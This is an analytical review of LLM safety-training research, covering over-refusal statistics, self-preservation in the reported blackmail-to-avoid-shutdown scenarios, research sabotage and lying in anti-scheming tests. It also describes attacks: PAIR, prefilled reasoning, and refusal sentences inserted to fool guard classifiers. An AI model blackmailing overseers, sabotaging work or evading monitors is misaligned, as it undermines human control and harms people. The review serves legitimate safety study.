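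The influence may be weak because every request labelled unsafe in the fine-tuning data also comes with a refusal. The model can learn to refuse from the request itself, as in ordinary refusal training, and ignore the classification token. *Safe Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem with a "safety bit" inside the model. Its training set pairs each of 9,000 ordinary instructions with two responses, a helpful one for when the bit is 1 and a stock refusal for when it is 0. Since the instruction is the same in both cases, the model has to use the bit to choose the response, although a wrong bit will then produce a wrong response.

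The label also failed to give the model a clear boundary on disguised requests. The classifier's probability that the text was safe stayed close to 0 for most direct attacks but fluctuated around 0.5 for nested stories. This is more direct evidence of uncertainty than the entropy test provided, and it came from a model trained on explicit labels. If the implicit task were the main cause of the unclear boundary, making the task explicit should have helped more.

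The results are therefore good evidence that a built-in filter works, but weak evidence for the hypothesis that motivated it. In a summary for general readers, Li and Kim compare the signal to "an internal safety monitor". Such a monitor can work without this training. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* also cut attack success sharply, and it read the models' hidden states without any change to their parameters. A fairer test of the hypothesis would train two models on the same refusals, include the label for only one, and then attack both with no classifier or inserted text during generation.

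### The missing measurement of over-refusal

Any filter will sometimes block harmless text, but Li and Kim did not report how often theirs does. They measured safety only by attack success and did not use a benchmark for over-refusal, such as *XSTest*. Mistral's scores on general tests fell slightly, from 7.56 to 7.38 out of 10 for conversation and from 59.1 to 58.2 percent on MMLU. These scores are too high for a model that refuses most requests, but it could still refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, since the tests include few of them.

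Some of those scores may not reflect the full system. Mistral's mathematics and MMLU scores are identical to those from an appendix test in which the model ran without the classification token and so had no label to trigger a refusal.

Repeated checks make over-refusal a serious possibility. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags harmless text in 1 percent of checks, and its errors are independent. If one unsafe label is enough to trigger a refusal, the chance of interrupting a harmless response over 40 checks is:

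$$1-0.99^{40}\approx 0.33$$

If the rule requires three unsafe labels in a row, the chance drops to about 0.004 percent. Waiting probably helps much less than this suggests, because consecutive checks can cover many of the same words and repeat the same mistake.

The safest settings are also the most likely to block harmless responses. On nested stories, attack success was 2 percent when one unsafe label triggered a refusal, 6 percent when the rule required two or three, and 14 percent when it required four or five. Only the strictest of these rules matches the 2 percent in the main results, and Li and Kim warn that it makes false positives more likely. The cutoff for labeling text unsafe had an even larger effect. Attack success was 6 percent when text counted as unsafe if its probability of being safe was below 0.5, and 66 percent when the cutoff was 0.1. Each failure seems to count as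 2 percent in this test, which implies about 50 prompts, so small differences are unreliable.

The classifier's window of ten recent tokens may itself cause errors because, without the request, a line from a crime novel can look just like a line from real instructions. But with a 20-token window, attack success on nested stories rose from 6 to 16 percent.

Li and Kim acknowledge that they could not test models above 10 billion parameters, and that they did not evaluate the helpfulness of the Llama version because their training was too limited to make it as helpful as Meta's. The malicious and harmless training requests also came from different datasets, so the classifier could do well by learning the phrasing of ALERT's requests, much as the probes that Wang and colleagues studied learned phrasing instead of harm. Testing the classifier on harmless requests written in the style of ALERT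 would show whether it relies on phrasing.

### Shortcuts that classifiers learn from labels

Safety guards, the separate classifiers that developers use to filter prompts and responses, are the strongest counterexample to the idea that explicit labels ensure correct judgement. Guards are trained on responses explicitly labelled as harmful or harmless, but *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that many still learn a shortcut and treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless.

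In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, 10,651 of the responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and none of these is labeled harmful. In a second training set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are. A guard can therefore label nearly all refusals correctly without examining the rest of the response.

They tested for the shortcut by inserting a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" at the start of harmful responses and leaving everything else unchanged. As a control, they inserted sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table shows the percentage of harmful responses whose label changed from harmful to harmless with at least one of three refusals, and the percentage whose label changed with at least one of three control sentences.

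| Guard | Training data | Refusal inserted | Control inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not disclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

More complete refusals had a larger effect. Inserting "I cannot" changed 4.6 percent of WildGuard's labels, while "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" changed 37.7 percent. Writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict did not protect the two GuardReasoner models. Guards trained on Aegis2 were barely affected. That dataset includes 5,200 additional safe responses, many of which explain the harm or offer an alternative rather than only refusing. The guards differ in other ways too, but the underspecification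 argument predicts this pattern, because more varied examples make the shortcut less useful.

The affected guards could still judge content. Switching off between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of each network's components cut the average rate of changed labels across seven guards from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. The guards remained about as accurate on ordinary responses and still recognised real refusals.

Li and Kim's classifier may not have learned this shortcut, because during fine-tuning its token receives only requests as input, never a refusal paired with a label. It could still have learned a similar shortcut from how the requests were phrased.

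Li and Kim's measurements may also be affected. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge most responses first, and GPT-4 rechecked only the ones it flagged. Their system inserts almost the same sentence that changed the guards' labels, so Llama Guard 3 could have missed a response that contained both a refusal and harmful content, and GPT-4 would never have checked it. The larger Llama Guard 3 was not very sensitive to refusals at the start of a response, but refusals at the end changed up to 23.9 percent of its labels on another test set. Even an error of that size could not explain a fall from 93 to 0.4 percent, and on their own test data the two-step procedure agreed completely with GPT-4 alone. The problem mainly makes the smallest differences in their results less certain.

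### Writing the decision before the reply

*ShallowDefend* puts the label in the text the model writes. Before each reply, the model assesses what the user is trying to do and whether helping could cause harm. It then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and replies accordingly. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which may look harmless.

They trained the model with reinforcement learning on conversations known to be harmful or harmless. The reward was 1 if the decision in the last turn was correct and a reply followed it, and 0 otherwise. A program can check this by comparing two words, so no judge is needed. The harmless conversations resembled the harmful ones in form and length, which removed some of the cues that ALERT and Alpaca may have given Li and Kim's classifier.

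The table compares this training with the original models, the same instructions without training, and supervised fine-tuning on safe replies to the same conversations. It shows the percentage of safe responses to attacks and the percentage of harmless *XSTest* prompts that the models refused.

| Model | Version | Safe, average of five tests | Safe, human-written attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
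|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned on safe replies | 75.9 | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on decisions | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instructions only | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on safe replies | 59.9 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
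| Qwen3-8B | Trained on decisions | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 |

Both models became much safer on average when trained on decisions than when trained to imitate safe replies, though for Llama the difference on human-written attacks was within the margin of error. Over-refusal doubled in Llama and more than tripled in Qwen. Li and Kim's method may also increase over-refusal, but their experiments would not have detected it.

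The written decision mattered more than the assessment. In versions of Llama trained with an outside judge as the reward, removing the decision lowered safety on every test. On human-written attacks, the model without it did worse than the original. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly made the decisions less precise.

Training also changed the replies themselves. When forced to write "comply" before replying to harmful requests, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models still gave mostly safe replies. This is better evidence than Li and Kim's experiments that supervising a verdict can change a model's own behaviour. In those experiments, direct refusals returned to their earlier level without the classification token. However, the default training adjusted the words of the reply along with the decision, so the models may have become more cautious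 without learning better judgement.

The weakness of *ShallowDefend* is that the model decides only once per turn. The researchers forced the decision to be "refuse" and then supplied the first words of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a few words removed most of the protection. The trained Llama lost its protection gradually, while the trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained one. Repeated checks, like those of Li and Kim, are meant to counter this attack.

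The simplest version of the reward also ignores the content of the assessment, so a model can receive the full reward for a correct decision reached for bad reasons. Training on written reasoning, by contrast, also teaches the model to produce the reasons.

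## Training models on written safety reasoning

Hu et al. and Wang et al. both got large gains from training small models on written reasoning. The first large test of this approach was OpenAI's deliberative alignment in December 2024.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI starts from a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Safety training then has five steps:

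1. Developers put the safety specification for the relevant category of request into the system prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, then an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the specification, scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
3. The developers delete the specification from the prompts and keep the reasoning and the answers.
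4. They fine-tune the model on these examples.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses, and a reward model that has the specification scores them.

The deletion in step 3 is what makes the model learn the rules. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer, the loss for one example is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$$

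Removing the specification from the prompt means the model has to produce the rules from memory, when it could otherwise make $c$ probable by copying from the specification. For the burglary request, $c$ might state that the user wants help with a crime and that the policy forbids such help. The loss then includes terms for tokens that explain what is wrong with the request, which a bare refusal doesn't contain. Nobody has to write the reasoning or the answers by hand.

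OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, and on the harmless prompts in *XSTest*. o1 had the best combination of results, avoiding more harmful outputs while being more permissive with harmless prompts. A model that had only learned to refuse more often would have done worse on *XSTest*. But o1 differs from the other models in many ways besides its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the method contributed.

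The blogger thezvi argued in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in the test were essentially designed against models that don't deliberate, so attackers may yet find ones that exploit the reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, where an argument planted in the reasoning made the model comply, suggests that they can. The method also seems to work only partly on subtler misconduct. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* used it to train o3 and o4-mini not to lie, falsify work or hide rule-breaking. Such behaviour fell sharply but did not disappear, and it probably fell partly because the models noticed they were being tested.

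### Knowing the rules and having time to think

OpenAI blamed earlier failures on models having to infer the safety standards and respond instantly. Deliberative alignment changes both at once. The introduction to OpenAI's paper, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, mentions ablations of the training stages. Supervising the reasoning gave the model "a strong prior", and reinforcement learning then refined it. Because both stages teach the model to reason about the rules, the ablations don't show whether a model that knew the rules would do as well without time to think.

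In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied only how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning, without training them against the attacks. As computation increased, the attack success rate tended towards zero in many cases, with important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped mostly when a model was already fairly robust, and helped more when the parts of an attack resembled its training data. More reasoning therefore seems to build on what a model has already learned about safety, and to do little for a model that has learned almost nothing.

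Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested the rules more directly, using the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Deepthought-8B. In some versions, they put either detailed rules or a short rule with example cases in the prompt and told the model to reason about them. In others, they trained the model on 500 harmful requests and tested it without such a prompt. The table shows attack success, in percent, on StrongREJECT for the request-rewriting attack PAIR and for persuasive prompts that use misrepresentation.

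| Version | Llama, PAIR | Llama, persuasion | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Rules in the prompt | 78.3 | 62.3 | 55.8 | 26.9 |
| Cases in the prompt | 72.2 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuned on direct refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning from rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning from cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
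| Reinforcement learning with cases | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

Rules in the prompt made Deepthought harder to attack but made Llama much easier to attack. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model also became easier to attack. Both Llama models had the rules and room to reason, so that combination is not enough to make a model harder to attack. Jin and colleagues suspect that long lists of rules lead a model to look for the listed hazards and overlook others. Llama, which had no special training in reasoning, may also have reasoned its way into complying, as the Qwen3 models in thinking mode seem to have done in the tests by Yan and colleagues.

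Deepthought lost most of the benefit of the rules when it was fine-tuned on reasoning about them instead of being given them in the prompt. The PAIR attack succeeded 55.8 percent of the time with the rules in the prompt and 79.9 percent of the time after fine-tuning. Evidently, training on 500 examples did not get the rules into the model's parameters.

Direct refusals also gave more protection than reasoning from rules in all four columns, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found. This is probably because of the quality of the reasoning. GPT-4o wrote most of it in those earlier experiments, whereas here the models being trained wrote their own. Jin and colleagues inspected their data and found flawed reasoning that ended in harmful help, as well as refusals with no reasoning.

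### Unsafe answers that survive the training

Developers of small models often have a stronger reasoning model, called the teacher, write the training examples. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) paired seven teachers with six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers read the safety policies, and the students trained on the teachers' reasoning and answers with the policies removed.

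Larger teacher models gave safer responses, but training on their reasoning did not reliably make students safer. Small teachers could also damage students' other abilities, and training on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut the largest student's general test scores by about half.

Pathmanathan and Huang then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts on which a student had failed when sampled once, more than half of the eight responses were safe. This is much stronger evidence of usable safety knowledge than one safe response in 128, but it also means that the students' behaviour depended partly on chance.

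To find where the unsafe responses came from, they compared each student with the same model before training. The two versions' predictions had a lower KL divergence on unsafe responses than on safe ones, and their hidden states at the last token had a higher cosine similarity.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this similarity as a filter, choosing the response with the lowest similarity out of eight. The table shows the relative change in attack success, in percent, compared with drawing one response. For example, a fall of 31.3 percent would reduce a success rate of 40 percent to about 27 percent. DAN and WildJailbreak are both jailbreak tests.

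| Training and selection | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, random choice | +1.5 | −0.3 | +2.6 |
| Fine-tuned, most confident response | +46.2 | +75.5 | +87.2 |
| Fine-tuned, least like the old model | −28.2 | −31.3 | −35.4 |
| Then reinforcement learning, least like the old model | −21.9 | −35.3 | −48.0 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning, least like the old model | −0.8 | +0.5 | −2.3 |

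The filter doesn't need an outside judge of safety, so it avoids the main objection to the best-of-N test by Wang and colleagues. It also works after reinforcement learning. Choosing the most confident response made safety much worse, which suggests that the students were often most confident when answering harmfully. A drawback of the filter is that scores after fine-tuning fell by 7.6 percent in mathematics and 11.4 percent in general knowledge.

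Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model, but their measurements also fit a simpler explanation. The students trained on safe responses, so training should have changed them most when they write such responses. A harmful answer is unlike the training examples, so the model before and after training should agree on it more, wherever the tendency to write it came from. The students were also chat models that already had some safety training, so the "base" model is not unaligned. It would help to know how often the original model gave harmful answers to the prompts on which the trained model failed.

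The evidence for the word "deep" in the paper's title comes mainly from attacks with PAIR. Training on reasoning cut their success rate from 68 to 18 percent for one 7-billion-parameter student, but only from 88 to 68 percent for a 1-billion-parameter student. Adding the filter left the first rate at 18 percent and lowered the second only to 66 percent. The gains over ordinary training are clear, at least for the larger model, but they don't establish that alignment extends through the whole response, which is what Qi and colleagues mean by "deep".

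### Shortcuts in reasoning models

A model that writes out its reasoning can still base its answer on cues in the prompt. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found that reasoning models with near-perfect safety scores relied on sensitive words, such as "exploit", and on the chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that wrap a user's message. Removing the template while leaving the instruction unchanged made the models less safe on every benchmark.

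Liu and colleagues call this a formatting shortcut, meaning the model has learned to associate the template with refusing. The work on hidden states suggests another explanation. *Any-Depth Alignment* found a strong safety signal at the template's tokens, and Zhao and colleagues found the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, after the template. If a model uses those positions to turn its judgement into a refusal, removing them would weaken refusals even if its judgement was sound.

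They also tracked a model during reinforcement learning. Over the first 40 steps, reward, over-refusal and the safety gap between prompts with and without the template all rose. From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed but over-refusal kept rising, which they attribute to a switch from formatting to vocabulary. After that, reward levelled off near its maximum and learning almost stopped.

The last phase follows from how the training works. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes $G$ responses to each prompt. Each response then gets credit relative to the others:

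$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for response $i$. If seven of eight responses are safe and receive a reward of 1 while the other receives 0, the unsafe response has a value of about −2.65 and each safe one about 0.38. If all eight are safe, every value is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For a model that is safe 99 percent of the time, independently on each draw, about 92 percent of groups would be all safe. A model that scores high by refusing prompts with alarming words is therefore under little further pressure to learn the rule its developers intended.

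The remedy starts by finding the words that most affect the refusal. Liu and colleagues take a harmful request, mask one token at a time, and measure the average change in the log-probability of the refusal tokens. If masking "exploit" lowers the probability of each refusal token from 0.9 to 0.3, its score is about 1.10. If masking "the" lowers it to 0.88, the score is about 0.02. A high score doesn't prove that the word is a shortcut, because in some requests the alarming word is what makes the request harmful. So they ask GPT-4o to write harmless requests that contain the same words, and train the model to answer them helpfully. This automatically produces examples like the earlier Linux one for whichever words a model has come to rely on. For the template, they block the model's attention to the template's tokens and train it to give the same safe response.

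The method reduced the loss of safety caused by removing the template by up to 72 percent, and reduced over-refusal by more than 58 percent. The models were already reasoning models, so these improvements came from the contrasting examples and the altered inputs.

### Reasoning and answers that disagree

Training a model on written reasoning assumes that its answer will follow from that reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often it doesn't. They classed reasoning as safe if at least one sentence recognised the harm and used it as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect, or if a guard model judged the reasoning as a whole harmless. They counted a response as a mismatch if either its reasoning or its answer was safe, but not both. The table gives results on StrongREJECT as percentages. For the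 last column, an attacker supplied the start of the reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning recognises harm | Answer safe | Mismatch | Mismatch under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 89.1 | 99.4 | 5.8 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 49.8 | 53.0 | 23.6 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 99.4 | 2.6 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen2 14B | 65.8 | 61.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
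| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Zhou and colleagues describe unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer as the more common kind of mismatch. That must be true of Gemma under attack, because only 2.6 percent of its answers were unsafe. But for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer must have been more common, because at least 65.8 percent of its reasoning counted as safe and only 61.0 percent of its answers did. The difference between the two kinds of mismatch was therefore at least 4.8 points. Since together they made up 26.2 percent of responses, safe reasoning with an unsafe answer made up at least 15.5 percent. In those cases the model's reasoning often identified the harm, but the model helped anyway. This fits the late drop in refusal that Yin and colleagues found in distilled models.

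"Deceptive" is too strong a word for these mismatches, since the measurement doesn't show an intention to mislead. The standard for safe reasoning is also lenient. One sensible sentence is enough, even if the model later reasons against refusing, so some mismatches may come from reasoning that changed direction before the answer.

Zhou and colleagues attribute mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer to rewards that depend only on the final answer. They found that hidden states for harmful and harmless requests were much further apart just before the answer than just before the reasoning. But the model writes all its reasoning between those two points, so we would expect the states to move apart under any kind of reward. GPT-OSS-20B is better evidence that training can keep a model's answer consistent with its reasoning, because OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment and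 it had by far the fewest mismatches.

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on one model, a Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On JailbreakBench, the harmful share of the original model's reasoning was 0.69, and the harmfulness score of its answers was 0.45. Fine-tuning with STAR, which trains on reasoning that follows written policies, lowered these to 0.080 and 0.003. RealSafe, which also trains on safe reasoning, lowered the answer score to zero but left the reasoning at 0.207. The two measures use different scales, so the difference between them is not meaningful. Supervising the reasoning clearly improves it, but some harmful material can remain there even when the model refuses to answer, which matters when users can read the reasoning.

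Their own method adds a reward for agreement between the hidden state at the end of the reasoning and the answer:

$$R_{\text{cons}}=1-|p_z-p_y|$$

Here $p_z$ is the probability of safety that a small classifier estimates from the hidden state, and $p_y$ is an outside judge's probability that the answer is safe. If they are 0.2 and 0.95, the reward is 0.25. Training with this reward, along with rewards for safe hidden states and safe answers, lowered the two scores to 0.051 and 0.001. Luo and colleagues also prove that training can't settle on a policy with a large average gap between $p_z$ and $p_y$. But the proof assumes that a model can shift its hidden state slightly without changing what it writes. Under that assumption, the model could close the gap by changing only its hidden state, leaving the written reasoning as harmful as before. The measured improvement in the text is therefore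 more convincing than the theorem.

### What reasons do to over-refusal

The evidence that training on written reasons helps is more consistent for over-refusal than for attacks. In *Refuse without Refusal*, rationales without a refusal statement led to fewer mistaken refusals, and the training loss may explain why. A stock refusal is the same after every harmful request, so any cue those requests share helps the model predict all of it. A rationale about burglary contains words that would be wrong after a request about poison or a Linux process, so the model has to use what the request is about to predict them.

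The experiments by Jin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their 500 fine-tuning examples were all harmful requests, so nothing in the data showed the model when to help. Training on direct refusals of these requests greatly increased over-refusal, while training on reasoning from cases increased it much less. With case reasoning, the share of harmless *XSTest* prompts answered fell from 88.0 to 85.2 percent for Llama and from 88.8 to 86.6 percent for Deepthought.

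They also tried DPO, with the reasoned response as the preferred answer and a bare refusal as the rejected one. The models then answered 88.8 and 90.8 percent of harmless prompts, slightly more than before training. But they were less well protected than after fine-tuning. PAIR succeeded against Llama 37.8 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent after fine-tuning. Training the models against bare refusals apparently made them refuse a little less in general.

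Reasons alone do not prevent over-refusal, as the models studied by Liu and colleagues show. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) also found over-refusal, at a rate of 14.4 percent on *XSTest*, in a version of Qwen3-8B trained for safety with reinforcement learning. Two additions meant to preserve the model's usefulness cut the rate to 1.2 percent, and its accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 78.9 to 80.6 percent.

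### Reasoning that nobody wrote

*AlphaAlign* tests whether models can learn safety reasoning without written examples. It uses reinforcement learning on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The model must write safety reasoning before it answers and is rewarded for a correct decision, but it never sees an example of good reasoning. Models trained this way learned to give explicit grounds for refusing, and they gave fewer harmful answers and fewer mistaken refusals.

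The reward that Jin and colleagues use in reinforcement learning is nearly as sparse. A harmful answer gets −1, a refusal without reasoning gets 0, and a refusal with any reasoning gets 1. Training then subtracts the running average reward. Once that average reaches 0.8, a refusal with reasoning counts as +0.2 and one without counts as −0.8, so the model learns to avoid refusing without a reason even though such a refusal is safe. Jin and colleagues didn't grade the content of the reasoning because they found that it was generally sensible whenever the model refused.

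This reward gave Llama the best protection in the paper's table, and the share of harmless prompts it answered rose to 89.1 percent. The model had some help with its reasoning, because the prompt included a short rule and some cases during training. For Deepthought, direct refusals still gave far better protection against both attacks.

Reinforcement learning can only reward reasoning that the model already produces at least occasionally. If the responses in a group are all unsafe or all safe, each gets zero relative credit. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* addressed this by adding safe reference answers. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts in training rose from 24.3 to 49.7 percent, and the average safety error on tests fell from 5.2 to 2.4 percent. Written examples seem to be most useful at the start, which is consistent with OpenAI's remark about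 a strong prior.

Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning does not always teach a model to use that reasoning. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that can give its verdict before or after an explanation. After supervised fine-tuning alone, explaining first lowered its scores on all four groups of tests, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. After reinforcement learning, explaining first raised all four, by 0.1 to 2.9 points. These differences are small and come from a classifier, but they suggest that a model can learn to write explanations by imitation without learning to use them, and that rewarding correct verdicts makes the explanations useful.

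### How much of the hypothesis this supports

Li and Kim are right that bare refusals leave out something useful, since reasons from a good teacher make models more robust and reasons of almost any kind limit over-refusal. The results fit less well with the claim that models can't learn the judgement unless someone supplies it. *AlphaAlign* supplied a label for each prompt and left the reasoning to the model. That works only if the model learned most of what it needs for the reasoning in pretraining, so it supports the narrower account that models recognise much of the harm and have to learn to act on it.

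These experiments provide a good deal of evidence for underspecification but no new evidence for dilution, because none of them varied how much style or tone the models learned. Liu and colleagues found shortcuts that came from the safety data itself, in which templates and alarming words appeared alongside refusals. Contrasting examples reduced these shortcuts.

Training on written reasoning also leaves the model to infer that its answer must depend on its reasons, because the examples only show reasons followed by answers that agree with them. A model can learn to write both with only a loose connection between them, as the distilled models did. Developers who add reasons to the training data still have to reward this dependence, or test for it by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

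## Whether teaching principles changes behaviour beyond refusals

A chatbot can refuse a request for burglary tips. A model working as an agent, which carries out a task with tools such as email or a web browser, may get only harmless instructions and then come across a chance to do harm partway through. It has no harmful request to refuse, and its training may have included nothing like the situation. If models learn more from reasons than from examples of correct behaviour, the difference should be easiest to see in such cases.

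### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In one scenario, a model whose main goal is to serve American interests learns from company emails that Kyle, who is about to decommission it, is having an affair. Models that blackmailed him often wrote that this "could be considered blackmail" but did it anyway, because a shutdown would stop them from serving their goal. They had recognised the problem, like the reasoning models that identify a harmful request and then fulfil it.

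In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models. Safety training might have rewarded it by mistake, it might have spread from training in other abilities, or safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third. Nearly all the safety training consisted of chats without tools, so a model acting as an agent would have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. Pretraining text includes a good deal of science fiction in which AI systems misbehave, and a model that treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story may continue it by misbehaving too.

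A related test supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The other names presumably separated the model from the character that safety training had shaped. However, the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

### Good behaviour, good reasons and good advice

To close the gap, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 further. They measured its average rate of misaligned actions in three tests, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario could not have been in its pretraining data.

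Kutasov and colleagues began with about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the tests, and kept only those in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these transcripts is the equivalent of refusal training for an agent, and it lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from RLHF worked even worse, they think because that model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations.

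They then generated new responses with instructions added to the system prompt, such as to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, much as OpenAI deletes the specification in deliberative alignment. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

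The most efficient data was quite different from the tests. In this "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, because the people who know the grid should decide. It suggests letting the defences act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

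The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions in percent.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3 |
| The same, enlarged to about 85 million tokens | about 1 |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1 |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' prompts | 2 |
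| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19 |

Three million tokens of advice therefore did as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice also seemed to carry over better to other situations, since the model trained on it did best in a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, but the example shows that training on scenarios close to a test can improve the score while leaving a wider problem that the test no longer detects.

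### What the models learned from the reasons

The "reasons" in these experiments are explanations, in the visible answer, of why one action is better than another. Kutasov and colleagues switched off extended thinking, the private chain of thought that Claude can write before it answers, in all the datasets in the table. The training therefore didn't teach the model to deliberate privately first, so it separates the effect of reasons from the effect of thinking time more clearly than deliberative alignment does.

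The experiments separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the behaviour shown less well. Rewriting the responses cut the rate from 19 to about 1 percent, so the content of the advice clearly matters. But Claude could change both the advice and the explanation, and better advice might have helped without any explanation. The test-like scenarios have the same problem. In one of the plainer examples, an assistant for ship repairs declines to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity", which is already a reason. In an example from the improved set, the assistant reasons at greater length and lists its obligations, but it also behaves differently, finishing its assigned work and objecting to an unfair evaluation through proper channels.

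The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since some comparisons gave similar results with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset. A cleaner test of whether the explanations matter would delete them from the rewritten responses and leave the decisions unchanged. If the rate stayed near 1 percent, the good decisions would be enough to produce the gain, but if it rose to nearly 19 percent, the explanations would account for most of it.

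The advice data is also closer to the tests than its form suggests. Its production began with a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, which was a willingness to take extreme action in the model's own interests, along with a request for relevant principles from the constitution. The users in the data could often reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, which is also the temptation in the blackmail scenario. It is impressive that the model learned to apply to its own actions a principle it had seen only in advice to others, but the moral problem was much the same in both.

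### Unused tools and fictional stories

Other changes helped without adding explanations to the responses. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to ordinary reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request in a chat. The tools were never useful for the task and the user's request stayed the same, yet the rate of misaligned actions fell faster during training, by a small but significant margin.

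The underspecification argument can explain this result. If every safety example is a chat without tools, a model can learn to behave well only when there are no tools. Adding tool definitions to these chats rules this out, even if the tools are never used. But the team also made the system prompts more varied and complex, so the tool definitions may not be the only cause.

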